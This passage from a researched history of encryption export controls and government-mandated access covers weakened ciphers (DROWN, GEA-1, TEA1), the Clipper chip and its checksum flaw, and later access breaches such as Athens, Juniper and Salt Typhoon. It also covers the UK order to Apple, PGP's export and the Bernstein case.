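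Threatpost (2016), a security news site, reported that the share of servers vulnerable to DROWN had fallen from 33% to 16%. It seems to have compared the starting figure for all servers with the later figure for trusted ones. The share fell from 33% to 28% for all servers and from 22% to 16% for trusted ones. Adrian told Threatpost that fixing FREAK and Logjam took only a change of settings, while fixing DROWN could mean tracking down old software on another server or in another country.

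### Phone ciphers: A5/2 and GEA-1

European phone standards had the same problem under European export rules. GSM, the digital phone system that spread worldwide in the 1990s, had two main ciphers for calls. A5/1 was the stronger, and operators in many countries outside Western Europe got the weaker A5/2. The designers kept both secret. Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, who had found the flaw in Netscape's random numbers, broke A5/2 with Lucky Green in 1999, soon after researchers reconstructed it from a phone.

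A5/2 also endangered calls in countries that did not use it. In 2003 the Israeli cryptographers Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller pointed out that a phone used the same key with either cipher. An attacker with a fake base station could make a phone switch to A5/2, recover the key in less than a second and use it to decrypt a call that A5/1 had protected. The industry barred A5/2 from new phones in 2006 and 2007.

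The evidence that export rules caused A5/2's weakness is mostly circumstantial. A5/1 and A5/2 were ciphers for the same phones and took keys of the same length, but A5/2 was much weaker and went to export markets. That is hard to explain without export rules, but it does not show what each government asked for.

The evidence on GEA-1 is much better. This 1998 cipher used a 64-bit key and protected mobile internet traffic under GPRS, the data service that GSM phones used from about 2000. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* that anyone who knew 65 bits of the cipher's output could break it with about 2⁴⁰ trials and 44.5 gigabytes of memory. An attacker can get those bits by guessing a predictable part of a message. Searching all 64-bit keys would take about 16.8 million times as many trials.

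GEA-1 uses the key to fill three stores of bits, called registers A, B and C. Registers A and C hold 64 bits between them, so they should be able to take almost any of 2⁶⁴ combined values, but the way the cipher fills them allows only 2⁴⁰. An attacker lists the output of all 2³² values of B in a table, then tries the 2⁴⁰ combinations of A and C until one of them, combined with an entry in the table, gives the observed output.

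A weakness this large is very unlikely to be accidental. Gaëtan Leurent, one of the team, says in his slides *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2022) that the team generated a million random designs of the same type. Even in the worst of them, A and C could take 2⁵⁵ values. He adds that French rules in the 1990s allowed the export of 40-bit encryption, which matches the strength of GEA-1.

The evidence leaves little doubt that export rules caused GEA-1's 40-bit limit, but it does not show who decided to hide that limit behind a 64-bit key. The strongest evidence comes from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which designed the cipher. ETSI told the news site Motherboard that it had followed export rules that limited GEA-1's strength, according to XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored*. ETSI's evaluation from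 the 1990s had concluded that GEA-1 would generally be exportable under European restrictions. Charles Brookson, a specialist in GSM security, wrote in 2001 that looser export laws had allowed an improved cipher, GEA-2, about a year later. Beierle and colleagues could also break GEA-2, with more work, but found no sign of a deliberate weakness in it.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, noted that most websites did not use TLS at the time, so people who browsed on a phone depended on the phone network's cipher. Phone standards had banned GEA-1 from new handsets in 2013, but most handsets still supported it in 2021, according to *gea implementation* (2021), the notes to an open-source copy of the ciphers. Ruhr University Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* reports that after the researchers contacted ETSI, it decided that phones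 should drop GEA-2 too.

### Police and emergency radio: TEA1

TETRA is a radio standard that ETSI published in the 1990s. Police forces, ambulance services, railways and power companies use it in more than a hundred countries. ETSI kept TETRA's original ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, secret for more than twenty-five years. All four take 80-bit keys. In July 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue announced that it had extracted the ciphers from a radio. It found that TEA1 shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting anything.

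A 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values. An eavesdropper who tests a million a second needs 72 minutes to try them all, and Midnight Blue did it in about a minute on a modern graphics card. Someone with the key can listen to a radio channel and forge data messages, including those that some utilities and railways use to monitor and control equipment.

Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in July 2023 that ETSI reserved TEA2 for European police, emergency and military users, and offered TEA3 to similar services in countries friendly to the European Union. Countries such as Iran could get only TEA1, which also went to commercial users everywhere, including operators of critical infrastructure in Europe.

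ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" but said that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired its TETRA committee, told Zetter that the designers had needed an exportable cipher and that a 32-bit key would have been secure in 1995. But at the speed volunteers reached in that August's contest to break Netscape's 40-bit key, searching all 32-bit keys would have taken about 16 minutes, although TEA1 might have run faster or slower than Netscape's cipher.

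Zetter also cites a leaked US diplomatic cable from 2006 about an Italian company that wanted to sell TETRA radios to the Iranian police. When American officials objected, the company replied, evidently to reassure them, that the encryption was weaker than 40 bits. Supporters of export controls could count this as a success, because Iranian police who trusted an 80-bit key would have had 32-bit protection and no reason to look for something better. Refusing the sale might have sent them to another supplier.

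A hidden weakness harms defenders more than an open one. Anyone could find out that an export browser used 40-bit keys, and McKay's free program could fix it. A European power company that bought TEA1 could not know that its key had 32 effective bits, so it had no reason to add its own protection. Secrecy also delayed repair. Researchers broke export web ciphers within months of the first public challenge, but GEA-1's flaw went unpublished for 23 years, and TEA1's for even longer.

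In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported a similar weakness in an extra layer of encryption that some police and military users add to TETRA. One version of this layer cuts its 128-bit key to 56 bits.

### Careless maintenance

The main reply is that administrators and programmers, not old rules, keep weak ciphers running. Logjam offers the best evidence. The prime that 82% of the vulnerable popular sites used entered Apache in 2005, five years after Washington lifted most of the limits, and no government required it. A reader who had worked in banking commented under Edge's article that routine security scans had been flagging weak ciphers for years. FREAK needed a programming error in the browser, and DROWN needed servers to run a protocol that experts had known to be broken since the mid-1990s. Downgrade attacks also happen without export rules. POODLE, published in 2014, forced connections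 back to SSL version 3 and exploited a design flaw unrelated to short keys.

This reply explains why the weak ciphers lasted, but not why they existed. Adrian points out that Netscape drafted SSL version 3 while Bernstein's lawsuit against the export rules was under way, and argues that FREAK would not exist if the government had lifted the rules by then. He is probably right, because the temporary 512-bit RSA key existed only to satisfy the export limit. The rules also led to the fast version of DROWN. It does not need a 40-bit cipher, but it exploits an OpenSSL bug in the code that handled the unencrypted part of a key, and SSL 2 keys had an unencrypted part only because of export ciphers. These attacks required both the rules and the neglect. Neglect of old software is normal, so a government that requires a weak option should expect it to last much longer than the rule.

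Regulators also assumed that only a government could afford to break the permitted keys. The 512-bit limit was set in 1992, and Adrian and colleagues say it was meant to let only the NSA break the keys. It probably did for a while, but by 2015 anyone with $100 could break a 512-bit RSA key. The only remedy was to remove support for these keys from every machine.

### Who might have used the weaknesses

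There is little or no documented criminal use of any of these attacks. Adrian told Threatpost in 2016 that probably nobody had exploited the three web attacks, except "maybe FREAK by governments". He was not worried about someone using them on him in a coffee shop, but thought he might be in five to ten years, when they would run on a laptop. Virus Bulletin attributed the lack of crime to the attacker's need for a position between the victim and the website, which is awkward for ordinary thieves, who have easier ways to steal passwords. Intelligence agencies often have such a position already. The documented harm to defenders from the web attacks is therefore mostly repair work and long exposure, rather than known losses.

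The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence about governments, because most of these attacks leave little for a victim to find. In FREAK and Logjam, the browser shows its usual padlock. A server's log might record a request for an export cipher, but few administrators would look for one. DROWN is easier to notice because it needs thousands of SSL 2 connections, but the attacker can send these to a forgotten email server instead of the website. An eavesdropper on GEA-1 or TEA1 only has to receive radio signals, which leaves no trace, and can record the traffic to decrypt years later.

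Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the NSA was decrypting traffic on a large scale from virtual private networks, the encrypted links that companies use to join their offices. It aimed to recover 100,000 keys an hour. The agency listened passively, without its targets noticing, but the documents do not explain how it recovered the keys. Adrian and colleagues argue that it could have done the long stage of the Diffie-Hellman attack for one widely shared 1,024-bit prime. They find the documents consistent with this but accept that the agency may have used another method. In 2019 they estimated that hardware able to complete the long stage in a year would cost about $13 million, which the NSA could have afforded, since its part of the US budget had been about $10.5 billion in 2012.

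That prime was not an export key, so the case does not show that any government used the weaknesses described here, though it does show that the public might not learn of such use without a leak. Zetter reports that other Snowden documents mention agencies collecting TETRA traffic in Indonesia in 2007 and in Argentina in 2010, but the documents do not show whether the agencies had to break TEA1 to read it.

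## The Clipper chip and later systems with built-in access

Short keys let the NSA read messages that exported products encrypted. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed another way to get this kind of access. Companies could sell and export strong encryption if it ran on a government-designed chip, called Clipper, and the government kept a copy of every chip's key.

### The warrant problem

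A judge can let the police tap a suspect's phone, but they can't understand the call if the phone encrypts it with a key that the phone company does not have. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 report in which the FBI warned that unregulated strong encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for crime. Making the police case in *Encryption and Law Enforcement*, the Georgetown University computer scientist Dorothy Denning (1994) accepted that encryption protects people from illegal eavesdropping but pointed out that it also interferes with lawful wiretaps. Courts approved 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, about three-quarters of them in drug investigations. Clipper's supporters wanted to keep this court-supervised power, not gain a new one.

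An AT&T product turned this worry into policy. In 1992 the company announced the TSD-3600, a box that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with 56-bit DES. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who was starting his career at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would buy the box, the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, and AT&T agreed to switch to it and recalled the DES models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, told a Senate subcommittee that the idea had been in development for about five years. Both accounts can be true if the idea predated AT&T's box and the box forced the government to turn it into a chip.

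Clipper also gave buyers stronger encryption. Its cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, so an eavesdropper had 16.8 million times as many keys to try as with DES, and 1.1 trillion times as many as with a 40-bit export product. A foreign company worried about thieves or rival firms would have been far safer with Clipper than with American mass-market software.

### How the chip worked

Each chip had a 32-bit serial number and its own permanent 80-bit key, called the unit key. The government planned to split every unit key into two 80-bit shares and give one to each of two agencies, NIST and an office of the Treasury Department. Anyone holding both shares could get the unit key by comparing them bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. One share alone revealed nothing about the key, because every possible unit key remained equally likely.

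When two Clipper phones connected, they agreed on a fresh 80-bit key for the call. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit access field, which contained its serial number (32 bits), the call's key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole field with a family key that all the chips shared. To listen to a call, investigators had to take these steps:

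1. They recorded the call and its access field.
2. They decrypted the field with the family key and read the serial number.
3. They sent the serial number, with proof of legal authority, to the two agencies, and each returned its share of the unit key.
4. They combined the shares, decrypted the call's key and used it to decrypt the call.

A Clipper chip's unit key never changed, so investigators or anyone else who had it could decrypt every call the chip had made or would make, including calls outside the dates on the warrant. Some commenters on the plan asked how the system would prevent decryption after a wiretap's authority ended. Nothing in the chip could do this, so enforcement depended on procedures for handling the keys.

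The government classified Skipjack, the family key and the checksum method, and the manufacturer sealed them inside tamper-resistant hardware. Anyone who knew Skipjack could have built a device that used the cipher without the access field. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. No one has since published a practical attack on the full cipher, so the commenters who suspected a second, hidden way into it were probably wrong.

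### Why a 16-bit check was too short

A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid access field from the other chip. But the receiving chip could check only the field's checksum. It did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify the encrypted copy of the call's key, and it could not check whether the serial number belonged to a real chip.

In 1994 Blaze found a way to defeat the built-in access by experimenting on a computer card that contained a later version of the chip. The NSA had given him the card and allowed him to write about it. The card rejected an access field if he changed any single bit or if the field was left over from an earlier key, so the checksum covered the whole field and depended on the current key. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so on average one random field in 65,536 passes. Blaze could feed random fields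 to his own card until it accepted one and then send that field to the other party. The other chip would accept it and decrypt normally, but an investigator who opened it would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

Blaze's 1994 paper on the flaw put the average search at about 42 minutes. Each extra bit of checksum would have doubled that, so a search against a 32-bit checksum would have taken about five years at the same speed. The field had no room for one, because the serial number and the key filled 112 of its 128 bits.

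The flaw hurt the police by letting a user keep a strong cipher and avoid the wiretap, but it did not expose users to eavesdroppers. A 42-minute wait made it useless for ordinary phone calls, though someone sending files or email could have prepared a field in advance. Within two weeks of the draft paper, NIST (1994) replied that the design had met its objective and was still the only technology that offered both secure communications and lawful wiretaps. Denning, who had helped evaluate the system for the government, also thought the flaw did not undermine it.

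They had a point, because anyone willing to write software to cheat the chip could more easily have used a different cipher. But if evading the system was that easy, it had a larger problem than the flaw, because the chip could catch only people who did not try to evade it.

### Comments and sales

NIST invited public comments on the plan in July 1993. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) summarises the responses from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the companies and individuals opposed the plan, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and forwarded 225 of their 298 comments, so they are poor evidence of public opinion. A Time/CNN poll in early 1994 is better evidence, and 80% of respondents opposed the chip after pollsters described it.

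| Objection | Industry organisations | Individuals | NIST's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could be a first step towards banning other encryption | 5 | 200 | The standard is voluntary, and the administration will not propose such a law |
| The cipher is secret | 15 | 193 | Secrecy stops anyone using the cipher without escrow |
| It may infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 | Investigators need legal authority to decrypt |
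| Criminals are unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 | The administration wants to make escrow devices widespread and affordable |

The fear of a ban had some basis, because the FBI's 1992 report had recommended prohibiting encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time. NIST's reply about criminals makes sense only if most of them buy the same products as everyone else. Many criminals are that careless, but Clipper would also have had to become the ordinary choice, which a voluntary standard could not guarantee.

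The government approved the standard in February 1994 for federal agencies that wanted it. To win AT&T's cooperation, it had promised to buy a large number of the phone devices, and in a February 1993 memorandum it planned for 9,000 at about $1,000 each. AT&T was the only company that made a complete product with the chip. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that the government was the only major customer and that most of the units it bought stayed unopened in storage for more than ten years. NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. For 9,000 phones, the running costs alone come to about $1,800 a phone each year.

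Too few people used Clipper to tell whether intruders would have stolen the escrowed keys, or whether the police would have caught more criminals with them. Its poor sales do show that buyers would not pay extra for a phone with a government key when they had a choice, but that is weak evidence against a compulsory scheme, which would have removed the choice. Blaze's result shows that skilled designers working in secret can miss a simple flaw in the feature that mattered most to them. The flaw came out only because the NSA let an outsider test the hardware.

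### Export permission in return for key recovery

After Clipper, the administration stopped asking companies to buy a chip and instead offered to let them export software with key escrow. The first offer, in 1995, allowed 64-bit keys if approved outside agents held copies. The second, in late 1996, allowed 56-bit keys for two years if companies promised to build key recovery.

The new name covered several arrangements. By then, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), "escrow" could mean that a trusted party held the authority to decrypt a message header containing the key, or even just that a company was ready to help the police. These versions needed no special hardware or government database, which addressed two of the complaints about Clipper, but users still had to trust someone else with a way to decrypt their messages.

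Jarvis and Martin examined why the government had given up key escrow by the end of the 1990s. They considered the spread of cryptographic knowledge, lawsuits over the export rules, opposition in Congress, and the industry's fear of losing sales abroad, and judged the last decisive. Just over a fifth of the 55 people they asked for interviews agreed, and they acknowledge that former officials and campaigners may have wanted to defend what they did in the 1990s. Blaze's simpler economic explanation fits Clipper especially well. Software was making encryption almost free, but Clipper required people to buy a chip for it.

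### The two expert reports

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, published *The Risks of Key Recovery*. The paper took the government's requirements as given. Investigators wanted to be able to decrypt both stored files and live communications without the user's knowledge, at any hour and within about two hours of a request, for nearly all the encryption in the world. The paper argued that any system meeting these requirements would be less secure and more expensive than one that did not have to meet them.

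Part of their argument is that key recovery undoes forward secrecy. Two computers have forward secrecy when they make a fresh key for each conversation and erase it afterwards, so that someone who later breaks into one of them finds nothing that opens the earlier messages. Key recovery requires somebody to keep that key or another key that unlocks it, such as Clipper's unit keys.

Key recovery would also concentrate risk. Stealing one person's key opens that person's messages, but robbing a recovery agent or bribing one of its clerks could open the messages of everyone it serves. "The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" expected that in a worldwide system, thousands of agents would have to check requests from thousands of police forces, each within two hours. A forged request would be hard to notice in that time.

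They also distinguished what companies wanted from what police wanted. A business may need a spare key to its files in case an employee dies or forgets a password. It doesn't need one for a finished phone call, because the two people can talk again. Companies would therefore pay for backup of stored data without a law requiring it, while access to live communications served only the government.

All eleven joined four more colleagues to publish *Keys Under Doormats* in July 2015, after the FBI's director and the British prime minister had renewed the demand for access. They repeated the points about forward secrecy and concentration, and added that newer systems use one key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so anyone given that key to read a message can also forge one. They also asked which governments would get access to a phone bought in one country and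 used in another. They argued that no government had published a design specific enough for outsiders to test, and they listed the questions such a design would have to answer, but they did not prove that safe access is impossible.

Supporters of access reply that companies already guard keys just as dangerous. Anyone who stole the key Apple uses to sign software updates could attack its phones worldwide, and Apple keeps it safe. Opponents usually answer that only a few people use a signing key, and rarely, while an access key would be used every day for many police forces. Large companies usually keep signing keys safe, but their failures can be serious. In 2023 hackers whom the US government linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, forged login tokens and read the email of about 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

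### Athens, 2004 and 2005

The first major public test of the experts' prediction came at Vodafone Greece. The software in its Ericsson telephone exchanges could copy live calls to the police, but Vodafone had not bought the companion program that staff would use to order wiretaps and log them. From about August 2004, intruders planted hidden code in four exchanges, turned on the copying function directly and sent the calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones. Because Vodafone lacked the companion program, the taps did not appear in any log that staff would check.

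The intruders listened for about seven months to about 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers, the mayor of Athens and an American embassy employee. In January 2005 they made a mistake in updating their code that stopped some text messages. Customers complained, and Ericsson found the code in March. Vodafone removed it before the police could trace the prepaid phones, whose owners switched them off.

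This case is very strongly linked to built-in access, because the intruders used the police function itself. They also wrote thousands of lines of code for a specialised exchange, and people this capable might have built their own copying function if none had existed. The police function still saved them work and made the code easier to hide. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former CIA officer who had worked at the embassy in Athens. If the suspicion is right, the intruder was an allied government, a threat people overlook when they picture only criminals stealing keys.

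### Juniper's firewalls, 2012 to 2015

On 17 December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Companies and government agencies used these firewalls to encrypt the links between their offices. The code altered the part of the firewalls that produced random numbers for making keys.

The generator, called Dual EC, keeps a secret number *s* and uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out which number someone used is not feasible. In simplified form, each round outputs *sQ* and replaces the secret with *sP*. An eavesdropper who sees *sQ* normally learns nothing useful. But if he knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, he can multiply the output by *d*:

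*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

Whoever chooses the constants can pick *d* first and calculate *P* from it. He can then use *d* to work out the generator's next secret from an output, which lets him predict every later output and the keys made from them. Real outputs leave out 16 bits, which he can find by trying 65,536 possibilities.

The NSA designed Dual EC, and NIST made it a standard in 2006. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2007. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014, after press reports on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted one. Juniper had added Dual EC to its firewalls in 2008 with its own value of *Q*. It meant to hide the output by running it through a second generator, but a programming error skipped that step. In 2012 somebody changed *Q* in Juniper's code. A team led by Stephen Checkoway showed in 2016 that the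 new *Q* would have let anyone who knew the matching *d* decrypt the firewalls' traffic just by listening.

Customers who installed the altered versions were exposed for up to three years. Juniper confirmed the change, but no public evidence shows whose traffic the intruders read, if anyone's. The link to government access is less direct than in Athens, because no law required Dual EC and nobody has shown that Juniper's original *Q* had a trapdoor. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had adopted the generator at the Pentagon's request, and that hackers working for the Chinese government had made the change. If both claims are true, American officials requested a component that could contain a trapdoor, and a rival state altered it to give itself access.

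### Salt Typhoon, 2024 onward

The United States did adopt a form of built-in access in the Clipper years. In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires phone companies to build their networks to allow court-ordered wiretaps. The law does not require the companies to decrypt calls that customers have encrypted themselves.

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese state hacking group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of Verizon, AT&T and other carriers and reached their wiretap systems. In November the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied some information subject to court-ordered requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

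By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American carriers among the victims. The hackers took call records covering more than a million people, many of them around Washington, and officials believed the hackers had obtained the calls or texts of fewer than 100 people. The targets included the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the presidential campaign. Officials thought the hackers had been inside the networks for one to two years before the public learned of the breach.

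The hackers did breach the wiretap systems, but it is uncertain how much of the damage came from that breach. They got into the networks mainly through known flaws in routers and other equipment, which would have existed without any wiretap law. Carriers would also have kept call records for billing. The theft of wiretap information is the part of the damage that depended on the access system. In December 2024 CISA advised officials and politicians at high risk to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which the service provider has no key. The FBI had complained about such encryption for years.

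| Case | Who was exposed | For how long | Was an access system involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | About 100 people, including the prime minister | About 7 months | Yes, the intruders ran the police wiretap function |
| Juniper | Users of the altered firewalls, number unknown | Up to 3 years | Possibly, through a generator that the NSA designed |
| Salt Typhoon | Customers of at least nine US carriers | 1 to 2 years before disclosure | Yes, but most of the theft may not have needed it |

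These cases confirm that capable intruders, probably states, use access that governments require or encourage, but they do not show how often. Carriers in many countries have run wiretap systems for decades, and the public hears only about breaches that somebody finds and discloses. None of the three cases involved a store of escrowed keys. The intruders took over the interception systems themselves, so splitting each key between two holders, as Clipper did, would not have stopped them.

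### The British order to Apple

Apple normally holds the keys to customers' backups, photos and files in iCloud, its online storage service, and can decrypt them under a court order. Customers can turn on Advanced Data Protection, which leaves the keys to most of this data only on their own devices. In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order covered users worldwide and required Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable". The *Washington Post* revealed the order in February, and Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain that month.

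The American government objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* then reported a second order, issued in September and limited to British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's challenge in October because of a "change in circumstances". Apple brought a new challenge in July 2026.

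For almost two years ministers refused to confirm that any order existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple one and rejected the claim that admitting it would damage national security (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). In *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*, Bruce Schneier (2026), one of the cryptographers who signed both expert reports, remarked that "we all kind of knew this". The order's contents remain secret. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), also describe a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president and the attorney general but not Congress.

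The government makes the same case the FBI made in 1992. A spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or parcels, and that "the online world is no different". They added that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice only required it to remain able to help. That is a fair description of ordinary iCloud accounts, where Apple already holds the keys, but for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, Apple would have to regain keys it chose not to hold.

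So far, the known harm to defenders is the loss of an option. As of 21 November, new British users could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, and existing users would eventually have to turn it off, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Nobody has published how many people in Britain used it or would have. A journalist or a company in London now has to trust Apple's servers and staff with backups that a counterpart in Paris can encrypt so that Apple cannot read them. In the 1990s the United States kept the strong browser at home and exported a weaker one, whereas British users now have weaker protection than users abroad. Privacy International, a claimant in the case, goes further in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, arguing that weakening encryption for anyone creates flaws that hostile actors will exploit. That warning would apply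 if Apple built a new way into encrypted accounts, but Apple says it never has and never will.

The benefit to the police is harder to judge. Britain keeps access to the backups of suspects who would have turned on Advanced Data Protection, but careful criminals have known since February 2025 to store their files elsewhere. Officials from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services after learning that such access existed. That may be true of most criminals, but the number of suspects who were using Advanced Data Protection is not public.

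The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful. Apple argues that the 2016 Act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers. The two sides expect to agree on a timetable for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

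## PGP, foreign products and what the controls denied their targets

A government can weaken the products its own companies sell, but a target can avoid them by using something else. The US export rules ran into this problem in June 1991, when an American programmer gave away an encryption program that anyone could copy.

### How PGP left the country

Phil Zimmermann, a software consultant in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to encrypt email and files on a personal computer. PGP combines public-key and shared-key encryption, as web browsers later did. Zimmermann worked quickly because he feared that programs like his would soon be illegal. A 1991 Senate bill included a resolution that communications systems should let the government obtain the plain text of messages.

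In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann recalls missing five mortgage payments while he wrote PGP. On 5 June 1991 he sent the finished program to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, a network that political activists used worldwide. The other posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, and marked the posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann thought the label controlled where the posting went, but it was only advice and had little effect.

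The first version of PGP was not strong. Zimmermann had designed its cipher himself, and the cryptographer Eli Biham soon found weaknesses in it. Volunteers in several countries then rebuilt the program. Version 2.0 came out in September 1992 in about ten languages. It used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys, and foreigners had written much of its code. Anyone abroad could now get 128-bit encryption for free, two months after the US government had agreed to ease exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys.

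US Customs began to investigate soon afterwards. In January 1996, after three years, federal prosecutors in California announced that they would charge nobody over the 1991 posting. They gave no reasons and, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, warned against reading a change of policy into the decision. In *News Release*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois (1996), suggested that the government may have wanted to avoid a court ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. He also warned that exporting encryption software without a licence was still illegal.

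The investigation frightened people. Hal Finney, who later set the challenge to break Netscape's 40-bit key, worked on PGP 2.0, but Zimmermann left him out of the published credits because Finney lived within reach of US prosecutors. The investigation also gave PGP publicity, and Zimmermann thought the government had made the program more popular.

### The printed source code

The rules restricted encryption software in electronic form, but banning a book was harder. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code, the human-readable instructions from which a computer builds the program. Zimmermann's preface to the book (Zimmermann, 1995) pointed out that readers could scan the pages back into a computer, and that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of something on library shelves. That September, in *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995), Michael Hortmann, a mathematician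 at the University of Bremen, described rebuilding the program from the book. He noticed that international booksellers were ignoring the foreword's warning that exporting the book might be illegal.

Volunteers repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 1997. Zimmermann's company, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., printed the code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totalling more than 6,000 pages and cited in its licence the export rule that exempted printed material. *Publish and be scanned* in The Irish Times describes how Ståle Schumacher and other activists bought the books and took them to Norway. More than 70 people across Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages, according to Financial Cryptography (2008). The books came out in mid-June and the volunteers finished at a Dutch hackers' festival in August, so the export rules delayed a legal foreign edition by about two months.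 Two people did all the work for version 5.5, so quickly that Ingmar Camphausen (1998) wrote to ask them how, in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*.

Only people who wanted to obey American law needed the scanned edition. A foreign company with a legal department might wait for it, while a smuggler could copy the American version as soon as somebody posted it. So for PGP, the rules delayed defenders more than the intended targets.

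### Bernstein's lawsuit

The export rules could hardly deny anyone a cipher if Americans could legally publish source code on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 over the right to do so. He had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher. The rules did not restrict hash functions, which reduce a message to a short fingerprint that shows whether anyone has altered it. But officials treated Snuffle as a weapon and told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish it.

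On 6 May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein, two to one, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Ninth Circuit, 1999). Judge Betty Fletcher found that the rules required scientists to get a licence before publishing, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. These features made the rules a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication, which the First Amendment rarely allows. *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that she compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. Judge Nelson dissented, accepting that people sometimes use source code to express ideas but denying that exporting it was normally a form of expression.

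This ruling never became binding precedent, though people often cite it as the one that made code speech in American law. The court agreed to rehear the case before a larger bench and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then loosened its rules on published source code, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the district judge ended it in 2003 by holding that Bernstein had no standing to sue. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, brought a similar case there, which produced the leading precedent. Junger explains in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that a different appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects computer programs.

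The government may have changed the rules partly to avoid losing in court, but software companies were also pressing for the change, and the order of events does not show how much each contributed.

### Counting foreign products

Two surveys measured the availability of foreign encryption products. For *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Lance Hoffman, David Balenson and colleagues updated a database that a security company had kept since 1993. They posted requests for information to mailing lists and discussion groups, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar did a similar survey, *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), during the later argument about government access. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter for products, then searched app stores, software archives and published lists.

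| | 1999 survey | 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Products from outside the US | 805 | 546 |
| Foreign countries | 35 | 54 |
| Leading foreign producers | Britain, Germany, Canada | Germany, Britain, Canada |
| Strength | at least 167 with ciphers stronger than DES | no difference in advertised strength from US products |
| Basis for judging quality | products bought or downloaded over several years | marketing material |

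Both teams said their counts were incomplete, so the fall from 805 to 546 does not mean that foreign supply shrank. Schneier and colleagues found very few of the 1999 products still on the market.

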